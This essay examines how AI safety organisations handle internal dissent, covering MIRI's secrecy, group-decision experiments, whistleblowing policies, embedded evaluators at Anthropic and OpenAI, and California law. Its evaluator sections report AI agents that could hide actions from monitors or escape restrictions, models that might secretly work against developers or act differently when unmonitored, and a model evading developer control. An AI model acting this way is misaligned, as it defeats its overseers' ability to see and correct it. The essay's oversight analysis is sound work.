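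A secrecy rule also hides the facts that people would need to judge the rule. If an institute withholds 30 results and 20 of them are dangerous, the rule is probably wise. If only one is dangerous, the institute has given up outside criticism of 29 harmless results to keep that one secret. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Waiting doesn't settle the question either, because if no disaster follows, defenders can say the rule worked and critics can say there was never any danger. Where a rule also keeps colleagues from knowing about each other's projects, as Taylor says it did at MIRI, most of the staff can't judge it either, which leaves only the leaders who made it.

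### Ten silent colleagues: an invented example

How much a leader can learn from silence depends on how likely a doubter is to speak. In a hypothetical example, a director initially thinks her research programme is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each of her ten colleagues will come to doubt it with probability 0.4 if it is unsound and 0.1 if it is sound. She hears no objection from any of them.

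Suppose first that people speak freely, so that a doubter objects with probability 0.9. If the programme is unsound, each colleague objects with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the chance that all ten stay silent is (1 − 0.36)¹⁰, or about 0.012. If the programme is sound, each colleague objects with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the chance that all ten stay silent is (1 − 0.09)¹⁰, or about 0.389. Since the director began with even odds, silence from all ten raises the probability that the programme is sound to 0.389 / (0.389 + 0.012), or about 0.97.

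Now suppose that restraint has reduced the chance that a doubter speaks to 0.1. The same steps give a very different answer.

| | Doubters speak with probability 0.9 | Doubters speak with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One colleague is silent, if the programme is unsound | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| One colleague is silent, if it is sound | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| All ten are silent, if it is unsound | 0.012 | 0.665 |
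| All ten are silent, if it is sound | 0.389 | 0.904 |
| Probability that it is sound, given ten silences | 0.97 | 0.58 |

Under restraint, even an unsound programme would draw no objections about two times in three, so silence gives the director little evidence that the programme is sound. If she doesn't realise that people are holding back, she will use the wrong column and put the risk that the programme is unsound at 3% when it is 42%.

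Her mistake is even larger if one colleague objects and the other nine stay silent. Where people speak freely, the probability that the programme is sound is still 0.86, because the nine would very likely have objected if they had doubts. Under restraint it is only 0.25. The objection is equally strong evidence in both cases, since an unsound programme is four times as likely as a sound one to provoke it, but under restraint the nine silences do little to offset it. A director who ignores the restraint will assume that the objector is eccentric and the other nine are satisfied, and will think the programme is probably sound when it probably isn't.

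The calculation assumes that, whether the programme is sound or unsound, one colleague's doubt makes another's no more likely and neither colleague affects whether the other speaks. Real colleagues read the same papers and often learned from the same teachers, and their employer may have chosen them for their shared beliefs. If all ten always doubted and spoke together, their silence would be no more evidence than one person's. Even where people spoke freely, that silence would raise the probability that the programme is sound only to 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.64), or about 0.59. Staff who all think alike can therefore mislead a director almost as badly as staff who are afraid to speak.

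Willingness to speak also spreads, because one objection may encourage others and one dismissal may silence a whole team. The example leaves out colleagues who have already resigned and assumes that those who remain can see enough of the work to judge it. If secrecy made them equally likely to doubt a sound programme and an unsound one, their silence would leave the probability at 0.5 even if they felt free to speak.

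### Experiments on dissent in groups

The example shows what happens if people keep their doubts to themselves, but not whether they do so or whether hearing those doubts would improve decisions. Social psychologists have studied both questions in the laboratory.

Asch (1952) asked people in groups of eight to say aloud which of three lines matched a given line in length. The right answer was easy to see, but seven of the eight had agreed with the experimenter beforehand to give the same wrong answer at certain points. The eighth did not know this. According to FORRT's *Conformity*, a summary from an open-science training project, the uninstructed participants gave the group's wrong answer 32% of the time, and 75% did so at least once. When one other person in the group gave the right answers, conformity fell to 5%.

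A single dissenter thus greatly affected what another person was willing to say. Asch also tested what happened when a participant lost this ally. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) describes one variation in which the partner answered correctly for a while, then said he had an appointment with the dean and left. Participants made some errors afterwards, but fewer than when the partner stayed and joined the majority. A critic who resigns may likewise discourage like-minded colleagues less than one who publicly gives in, though an experiment on matching lines is weak evidence for that comparison.

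The basic result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 participants, putting one uninformed person in each group with five instructed ones. They found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when money depended on the answers. For political opinions, which have no visible right answer, the conformity rate was 38%.

People may also fail to share what they know even when nobody is pressing them to conform. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the strongest, with eight good points and four bad ones, while his two rivals had four of each. When every member read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

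In the other groups, each student read about all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones. The four students still had all eight good points between them, and the experimenters had warned them that others might know things they did not. Even so, only 18% of these groups chose A. Discussion did not help. In the version where most students began by favouring the same weaker candidate, support for that candidate rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards.

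Stasser and Titus explained this by two biases in what people bring up. Members tend to mention facts that support the choice they already prefer, and a fact that several people know has more chances of coming up. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four will come up 76% of the time, but a fact known to one will come up only 30% of the time. A researcher who alone has seen an experiment fail is like the student with the unshared fact, even if her director would gladly listen.

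Stasser and Titus had also expected groups to do better if their members started out divided between the two weaker candidates, but they did not. Two decades later, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) argued that the earlier experiment was a poor test because it had tried to create disagreement by giving students different facts, and at most 15 of 57 groups had ended up with the intended mix of opinions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues instead asked people which candidate they preferred and formed groups based on their answers.

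Their participants, also students, worked in groups of three to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. As before, no member could identify the best candidate alone, because each had read only three good and three bad points about that candidate, and four good and two bad about each of the others. The results for 135 groups were as follows.

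| Members' opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All had full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups did best when the dissenter was right, but even a dissenter who was wrong helped them do better than groups that agreed from the start. Disagreement made groups talk longer, about 26 minutes on average instead of 15, and mention 71% of the available information instead of 54%. They sometimes discovered the merits of a candidate none of them had preferred. One of the groups that agreed from the start compared preferences, found that they matched, and chose the wrong pilot without exchanging any information about the candidates.

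This suggests that a mission critic can be useful even if her alternative is no good, because answering her forces colleagues to bring out facts they would otherwise not have mentioned. The evidence for that effect is modest. The difference between 2 of 28 groups and 12 of 46 only just reached statistical significance, and assignment to groups was not fully random. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also pointed out that dissent is worthless if nobody expresses it, and cited research finding that members of organisations often withhold differing views.

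### How far laboratory groups resemble AI safety organisations

The students met for an hour or two, and nobody in the room could dismiss them or refuse them a grant. They failed to speak or share even though they had almost nothing to lose, so in that respect the problem is probably worse in organisations than in the experiments. According to FORRT, people also conform more when they are unsure of their own judgement and when others in the group have high status. Both conditions are common in AI safety, where a junior researcher may have to contradict a founder about a technology that does not yet exist.

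Other differences favour the organisations. Their staff have months to think and can write long memos, while the students choosing a pilot had to give up their notes and rely on memory. Colleagues also know one another. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups the evidence in a criminal case and asked them to name the culprit. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence, but groups that included people who already knew each other did best when key clues were spread among the members. The friendships around Berkeley that make it hard to fall out with an organisation may also help its staff pool what they know.

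The largest difference is that the experimenters designed their tasks to have a best answer and told the pilot-choosing groups that one existed. People choosing a research plan for making AI safe don't know whether any of the available plans will work, and may not find out for many years. The experiments are good evidence that agreement among colleagues can be misleading and that voicing disagreement can improve a decision, but they can't be used to measure how much restraint has harmed a particular institute.

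### MIRI's failed research push as a test

MIRI is a natural place to look for such harm because it was unusually secretive and its leaders have announced how its research turned out. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020) reported that the research directions it had begun in 2017, most of them kept private, had made limited progress. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It was an attempt to find a practical new foundation for AI that people could direct safely, without relying on the methods behind today's systems, which learn by making many small adjustments to reduce their errors. Neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in the project to make it their main work.

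By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon they expected human-level AI. Some of the researchers involved were leaving, some were trying to rescue the project, and others were turning to new experiments. A year earlier, MIRI had described steady progress but admitted disappointment with the concrete results.

In the discussion under her December 2021 post, Taylor wrote that MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017, and that she did not believe its private research was as good as its earlier public work. She acknowledged that disillusionment might have led her to overestimate the change. Her view fits MIRI's announcement but adds little independent support. She left MIRI in June 2017, when the new push had barely started, and gave this opinion a year after MIRI had said that the push had failed.

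Readers can roughly check the part of her claim about publications. MIRI was still publishing mathematical work in 2020, including a new framework for thinking about agents and a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. But MIRI said its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so the published papers are a poor guide to its private research.

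Even if the private research was weak, the reason may have been the difficulty of the problem rather than restraint. Soares did not know whether the project had failed because of its execution, the difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the underlying theory. Outside critics might have caught mistakes in the theory or its execution, but they could not have made the subject easier. Hubinger, a MIRI researcher in 2020, admitted six years later that Anthropic still had no plan for the same general problem, which is some reason to think that openness alone would not have saved MIRI's project.

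When almost every project fails, a single failure is weak evidence about its cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project this ambitious has a 95% chance of failing under heavy restraint and a 90% chance without it. Restraint then halves the chance of success, from 10% to 5%, which is a serious harm. But seeing one project fail tells an observer almost nothing about whether restraint harmed it. Detecting the harm would require comparing many similar projects with and without restraint, and the field has too few of them.

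The leaders' conduct also counts against the idea that restraint had left MIRI unable to recognise bad news. They announced the failure themselves, and MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) also reported it. They held no formal fundraiser that winter, because they already had strong support and wanted to wait until their plans were more solid. They reported that many at the institute, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. They also considered housing a wider range of approaches, since they were now less sure which was best.

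They gave up after about three and a half years, which may have been reasonable or too long. A critic with access to the work might have persuaded them to stop sooner, but perhaps before they had given it a fair trial.

The case more clearly supports a narrower claim, that outsiders could not judge the work for themselves. Donors had given MIRI about $6.4 million in 2020 by the time of the announcement, and they learned that the main project had failed only when the leaders chose to tell them. The leaders were candid this time, but the donors had to rely on that candour. Outsiders could not check the verdict of failure either, so the abandoned research may have been more promising than Soares and Yudkowsky came to believe.

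The same difficulty affects later assessments. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the MIRI employee gave a personal opinion of a large research push. The employee dated it to 2020 and 2021, and it may have been a later effort than the one Soares described. The employee wrote that it had been "absolutely the right bet" but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". Both could be true, but readers cannot judge whether the bet was good without knowing what the researchers knew when they made it, and MIRI has not published that.

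After losing confidence in their own plan, MIRI's leaders said they remained pessimistic about most proposals from the rest of the field, and that their next directions would probably not resemble the ones popular elsewhere. They may have been right about those proposals, but their announcement is also consistent with their having learned to doubt their own results without hearing enough from people who questioned their general outlook.

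### The cost of constant dispute

Leaders who want to limit argument about the mission have some good reasons, the most obvious being time. If a team of ten spends one day in five debating whether its problem is worth solving, it loses the work of two people. When groups had to choose a pilot, those that disagreed took about 70% longer than those that agreed. That delay is acceptable for one important decision, but it adds up if the same people face it every week. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues noted that real dissent can also make groups less cohesive and members less interested in the task.

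Ambitious research also needs some protection from doubt. Most new ideas look weak at first, and a team that reconsiders its idea after every setback may never learn whether it works. The MIRI employee in the fundraising discussion thought that projects had almost no chance unless someone with a clear and ambitious vision owned them. Such a person will make little progress if she has to keep defending the same project.

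Critics are also often wrong. In the invented example, each colleague had a 10% chance of doubting a sound programme, but the chance that at least one of the ten would doubt it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A director who abandoned her plan whenever somebody lost faith in it would abandon most good plans. Some critics, perhaps because they work for a competitor or have a grudge, are as likely to attack a sound programme as an unsound one, so their attacks are not evidence that a programme is unsound.

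Even an honest critic may misremember events. In the same fundraising discussion, one participant accused Yudkowsky and others at MIRI of responding to disagreement with anger and attempts to humiliate people. In January 2026 the critic added a note admitting they had misremembered important details of past exchanges with Yudkowsky and a colleague, and asked readers to treat those recollections as unreliable.

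The critic also made an argument that did not depend on memory. The critic wrote that Yudkowsky's early warnings dated from a time when he expected programmers to build advanced AI by hand, and that MIRI's conclusions had hardly changed even though AI companies now train their systems on huge amounts of data. The MIRI employee answered that the method of building AI had never been central to the case, because any system powerful enough to do what people want from it would be very hard to make safe. Readers can weigh that exchange without deciding whether the critic is fair-minded or has a good memory. Much criticism of an organisation's mission can be judged this way, and a leader who dismisses it because of who is making it will miss the objections that are correct.

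The drawbacks of dispute are a reason to limit how often an organisation reopens debate about its mission and how many people must take part, but a much weaker reason to discourage anyone from stating a doubt. The director with ten colleagues could have avoided her mistake without a weekly debate if each doubter had told her once.

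## Safeguards inside organisations and through outside evaluators

A director who wants to hear doubts about a plan can ask a colleague to argue against it. This devil's advocate needs no courage, because everyone knows he is objecting on request. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, tested whether such a critic is as useful as a sincere one. Some groups faced a person who sincerely held a minority view. Others faced a person assigned to argue for that view, and the group either knew he agreed with it, knew he disagreed with it, or did not know his opinion.

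The sincere dissenter prompted more and better thinking than any of the three devil's advocates, including the one who believed what he was saying. In a related experiment that year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that devil's advocates tended to make people think of more support for the view they already held. A director who uses one could therefore become more confident in a plan that nobody had really tested. These were short laboratory discussions, but they suggest that she would learn more by protecting the colleague who actually disagrees than by asking a loyal deputy to play devil's advocate.

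### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department created the Dissent Channel in 1971, when the Vietnam War was dividing its staff. Employees can use it to object to a foreign policy without accusing anyone of misconduct, so it suits mission critics better than most formal procedures do. The message goes to the department's Policy Planning Staff, which passes it to senior officials and must give the author a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals and exclude personnel complaints.

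Diplomats have used the channel often, but the best-known messages seldom changed policy. In April 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, forwarded a protest by 20 American officials against their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killing of civilians. The government kept its policy and recalled Blood. In 2016, 51 diplomats unsuccessfully urged military strikes against the Syrian government. When about a thousand staff opposed President Trump's travel ban in 2017, his press secretary said they could "get with the program" or go. In July 2021, some two dozen staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left, and the government fell the next month.

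These messages may be a poor sample, because they became famous through leaks or because the dispute was already public. A message that quietly persuaded an official would attract less attention. Still, the channel guarantees only that someone will read and answer an objection. Blood's recall also shows that a rule against reprisals is weak when the people who dislike a message control its author's next posting.

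An AI company could copy the procedure at little expense by letting any employee challenge its plan in writing, naming a senior person who must answer, setting a deadline, and reporting each year how many challenges it had received. However, similar procedures at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not remove the fear of reprisal.

### Policies for raising concerns

Most company reporting systems exist to find breaches of the law or company rules. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit contracts. The policy offers an anonymous reporting line and forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith.

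In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Reports would normally go to the responsible scaling officer, but a report about that officer's conduct could go to members of the board. Google DeepMind's staff are covered by Google's public code of conduct, which bans retaliation and urges employees to speak up about anything they think isn't right.

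The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit led by Karl Koch that supports insiders at AI companies, began campaigning in 2025 for companies to publish their full whistleblowing policies. OpenAI was then the only leading AI company that had done so. A published policy lets a job applicant or an outside lawyer check who receives a report, what subjects it can cover and whether former staff can make one. The initiative also wanted evidence of how the systems work in practice, because a well-written policy is of little use if nobody trusts it.

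All these policies help most when an employee can point to a broken rule. An employee who thought Anthropic was reckless to drop its pledge to halt development would have had no breach to report, because the company had changed the rule rather than broken it. Google's wording is broad enough to cover such an objection, but a compliance office would have no obvious way to investigate it.

The best statistical evidence on internal reporting comes from ordinary businesses. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied more than a million reports that employees of US public companies made through systems run by NAVEX Global, a large supplier. An increase in use of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the following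 three years.

Stubben and Welch's result suggests that heavy use of a reporting system is more often a sign that staff trust it and managers hear of problems early than a sign that the company has many problems. However, they did not assign companies to have more or fewer reports, and well-run companies may both encourage reporting and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of whether a company listens to doubts about its mission, because a futile but lawful plan may never lead to one.

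### Reporting to a board or trust

An employee with a complaint about the chief executive needs a way to report it that bypasses him. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, could provide one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect directors. That power is most useful if the trustees know what is happening, so staff would need to be able to write to them directly.

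A route to the board can fail even when the message arrives. If OpenAI did warn Aschenbrenner for sending directors his security memo, he lacked protection afterwards. A company could protect employees who write to the board by requiring independent directors to approve any discipline against them for perhaps a year. The company could still punish a genuine leak, but managers would have to show the evidence to someone outside their chain of command.

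Boards also depend on managers for most of what they know. If one employee raises a warning and the chief executive confidently disputes it, directors may be unable to tell who is right without an outside expert.

### Independent advice before speaking

Many employees are unsure whether they have found a serious problem. A junior researcher may not know whether a strange test result is a warning or an ordinary bug. If she asks her manager about it, she has already raised the matter, and if she shows it to a friend at another institute, she may break a confidentiality clause.

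The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service lets an insider ask a question anonymously, without revealing confidential information, and finds independent experts to answer it. She might ask, without naming the model or company, how worrying it would be if a model behaved differently when its monitor was off.

An expert who can't see the logs has to rely on the employee's account, and may wrongly reassure her if she leaves out the decisive detail or needlessly alarm her if she has misunderstood it. She can tell a lawyer more because the conversation is normally privileged, but few lawyers can judge a training experiment. An employee with a difficult case may need both, and it would help if her employer stated plainly in its policy that seeking legal advice is not a leak.

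### Written rules on talking to outsiders

After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, the researchers asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. According to thezvi, a research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the researchers' recommendations. Thezvi thought OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, and called the quality of the eventual rules an early test.

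A useful rule would let employees know before a conversation whether it is allowed. It would list the organisations they may talk to, the subjects they must avoid and the apps they may use, and name someone who must answer questions about unclear cases within a few days. The answers should be in writing so that any permission stays on record. Such a rule would also protect the company, because an employee who ignored it could not plausibly claim to have misunderstood.

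Written rules can still restrain critics. If managers must approve every outside contact, they can refuse people likely to agree with the critic, and detailed rules make it easier to catch someone in a technical breach. An employer that wants its rules to be credible would publish them with security details removed and apply them equally to staff who brief friendly outsiders.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

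An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with working access to an AI company's staff and systems. Until recently, outside groups mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, and only an evaluator inside the company can see whether its monitors cover every use and what staff do when a model behaves alarmingly.

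Anthropic announced the most generous arrangement so far on 15 October 2026. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

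Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators place permanently in the largest banks, though METR is at Anthropic by agreement and a bank cannot refuse its inspectors.

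METR is the only evaluator on the highest of three planned levels. Evaluators on the middle level get less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. On the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, but excluded model architectures from these conversations because it feared leaks. This caution has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

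The exclusion covers the hard-to-monitor designs that Balesni campaigned against. An Anthropic employee who shared his worry could tell METR that she was worried, but not describe the design. METR might notice the design's effects by reading what the models write, but it would have to do so without her explanation.

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It had also reviewed earlier Anthropic risk reports, so the two reviews are not evidence of what the new access revealed. Anthropic had already supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for METR's review of its 2025 pilot report. The October agreement changed who chooses the interviewees, because an evaluator working in the building can also talk to people managers would not have chosen.

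### OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI had tried a smaller version that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the company's laptops never left the premises.

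The evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The findings are good evidence that outsiders with internal access can find what a company's own staff have missed. METR had run a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March, and also found new vulnerabilities.

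OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. According to the Hindustan Times, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two groups could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more transparency in future.

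METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted, so readers knew roughly how much to trust it. Without such a statement, readers of the summer summary could not tell whether OpenAI had removed a password or an embarrassing result.

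Access also has to last long enough. In the separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three researchers had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

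### The November agreements

In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire gave them less access than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described its access as not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed, though METR can set its own priorities within the agreed training run.

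The terms still include useful protections. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs and facilities. OpenAI decides whether to grant extra access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take a dispute directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its unredacted findings. The directors will therefore have at least one account of OpenAI's safety tests that managers have not edited. However, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those models may matter most.

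Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency", meaning openness about the conditions and limits of Apollo's own work.

Apollo soon used that openness. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relayed TechCrunch's reporting, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote in early December that OpenAI was interpreting the whole scope of the evaluation as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest run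 so far of reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for its answers), along with the run's transcripts and monitors, and could ask for more.

Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so the extent of the restriction remains disputed. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, called the access insufficient and expected that Apollo would have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Chen was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while talks were still open. But a company that can settle every such dispute in private has little reason to concede, and outsiders learned of this one only because Apollo was free to complain publicly.

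| Arrangement | Contact with employees | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Staff may talk to METR as to colleagues, except on excluded subjects | METR publishes without approval and can explain redactions |
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, July to August 2026 | Some technical staff | A summary, with redactions that the evaluators could not independently disclose |
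| OpenAI and Apollo, announced November 2026 | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo may suggest names | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect them |
| OpenAI and Transluce, from December 2026 | Not among the access that Transluce lists | One report on released models only, with a record of refused requests |

### Whether staff may speak freely to evaluators

At least on paper, Anthropic's employees may speak freely to METR outside the excluded subjects. OpenAI's employees have less freedom with Apollo because their formal conversations must be recorded and confidential matters are restricted to authorised staff, according to Infobae. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI selects the authorised staff.

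Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She valued these interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots", as quoted on Head Topics. She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

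Recording protects both the speaker and the company from misquotation, but it also prevents a critic from speaking anonymously. Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm whatever Apollo can't establish independently, which creates a similar problem. Suppose an engineer on a team of four tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this, the managers can probably guess who spoke. If they decline, Apollo can report the refusal, which gives readers some information, but the engineer has taken all the risk.

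Fear may limit these conversations more than the written terms do. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal, in the report carried by the Hindustan Times, that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in dispute with the company, but one would expect such fear after dismissals that OpenAI has not fully explained. A signed promise that no employee will suffer for what she tells an approved evaluator, even if a manager thinks she said too much, would address the fear more directly than a longer list of authorised names.

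Employees who question the mission itself gain least from these safeguards. Apollo's task is to assess four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developers, and none of the assessors has a mandate to say whether OpenAI should be building such models. But their reports could give these employees evidence. If Apollo finds that OpenAI cannot rule out this behaviour, an employee who wants the company to stop will have an argument that doesn't depend on her own word.

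### What a small nonprofit can do

Large companies have compliance offices, hotlines and independent directors, but an institute of eight people may have none of these, and its director may have filled the board with his friends. At MIRI, Taylor took her objections to Soares, who also judged her work.

Anonymity hardly works in an organisation so small that everyone can guess who wrote a complaint, so protection has to come from limits on what the director can do afterwards. The board could promise that he will not dismiss anyone who has objected in writing until an outsider has reviewed the reasons. It could also guarantee several months' pay to everyone who leaves, without requiring them to promise silence, so that a critic who lives with her colleagues can afford to lose her job and her room at the same time.

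Ten institutes with 12 staff each could keep costs down by sharing one part-time ombudsman, a neutral person who hears complaints in confidence. Each would pay a tenth of the salary, and no single director could dismiss the ombudsman. The ombudsman should come from outside the field, since almost anyone within it will know the people involved. For technical doubts, the board could invite a researcher from a different school of thought to read the closed work once a year under a confidentiality agreement and talk to each staff member alone. This would be a small version of embedded evaluation, and it would give donors an independent opinion of research they cannot see.

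Donors could make such arrangements a condition of their grants. But they would be a poor choice to receive complaints, because an employee who knows that her report might end the institute's funding has to weigh her colleagues' jobs against it. American charities state on their public tax return, Form 990, whether they have a written whistleblower policy. Donors can easily check this, but a charity can answer "yes" even if its policy is copied from a template and names the director as the contact.

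### Matching the safeguard to the critic

None of these organisations has compared similar critics with and without a given safeguard, so the table is based on judgement. It is also based on the assumption that each critic's own account of what went wrong is accurate.

| Critic | Safeguard most likely to have helped | What it would have left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher who thinks the institute's plan or forecast is wrong, such as Taylor at MIRI | A dissent channel with a named reader and a deadline, plus an ombudsman from outside the field | Leaders could answer her and keep the plan |
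| An employee who warns the board of a danger, such as Aschenbrenner | Independent directors' approval of any later discipline | Directors may lack the expertise to judge the warning |
| A researcher who works with outside safety groups, such as Korbak or Balesni | Published rules on contacts, subjects and apps, with permission in writing | The company could still keep model designs secret |
| An employee who finds that the company has broken its own safety policy | An anonymous reporting line that bypasses the managers involved | The company can change the policy |
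| A junior researcher unsure whether a test result is serious | Confidential advice from an independent expert and a lawyer | The expert cannot see the evidence |
| A departing employee who wants to criticise the company, such as Kokotajlo | Exit terms without a non-disparagement clause or a threat to earned pay | Future employers and collaborators may still avoid a critic |
| A colleague who has doubts but says nothing | Private interviews by an evaluator whom managers did not choose | She may expect that speaking would change nothing |

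## What the law protects, and whether it covers critics of the mission

A company can't withdraw the protection its staff have under a statute, as it usually can with a hotline or a promise of its own. But most whistleblower statutes protect people who report a breach of the law, and critics of the mission have seldom found one.

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, while the rules for private-sector staff mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so it does not protect their staff from dismissal.

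### California's general statute and SB 53

California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry. Employers may not retaliate against an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. The report can go to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the statute does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models. The statute also does not protect reports of dangers that break no law.

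California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, partly fills the second gap. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known examples, though others may have qualified without publishing how much computing they used. A research institute such as MIRI does not train models on this scale, so only the general statute protects its staff.

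Under SB 53, employees can report dangers that break no law only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". One such incident is a loss of control over a model that results in injury or death. LawAI thinks this definition of who can report could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition as too narrow.

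These covered employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

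- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a person does not count, however large. A model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate accidents over several months might not count either, because no single accident would pass the threshold.

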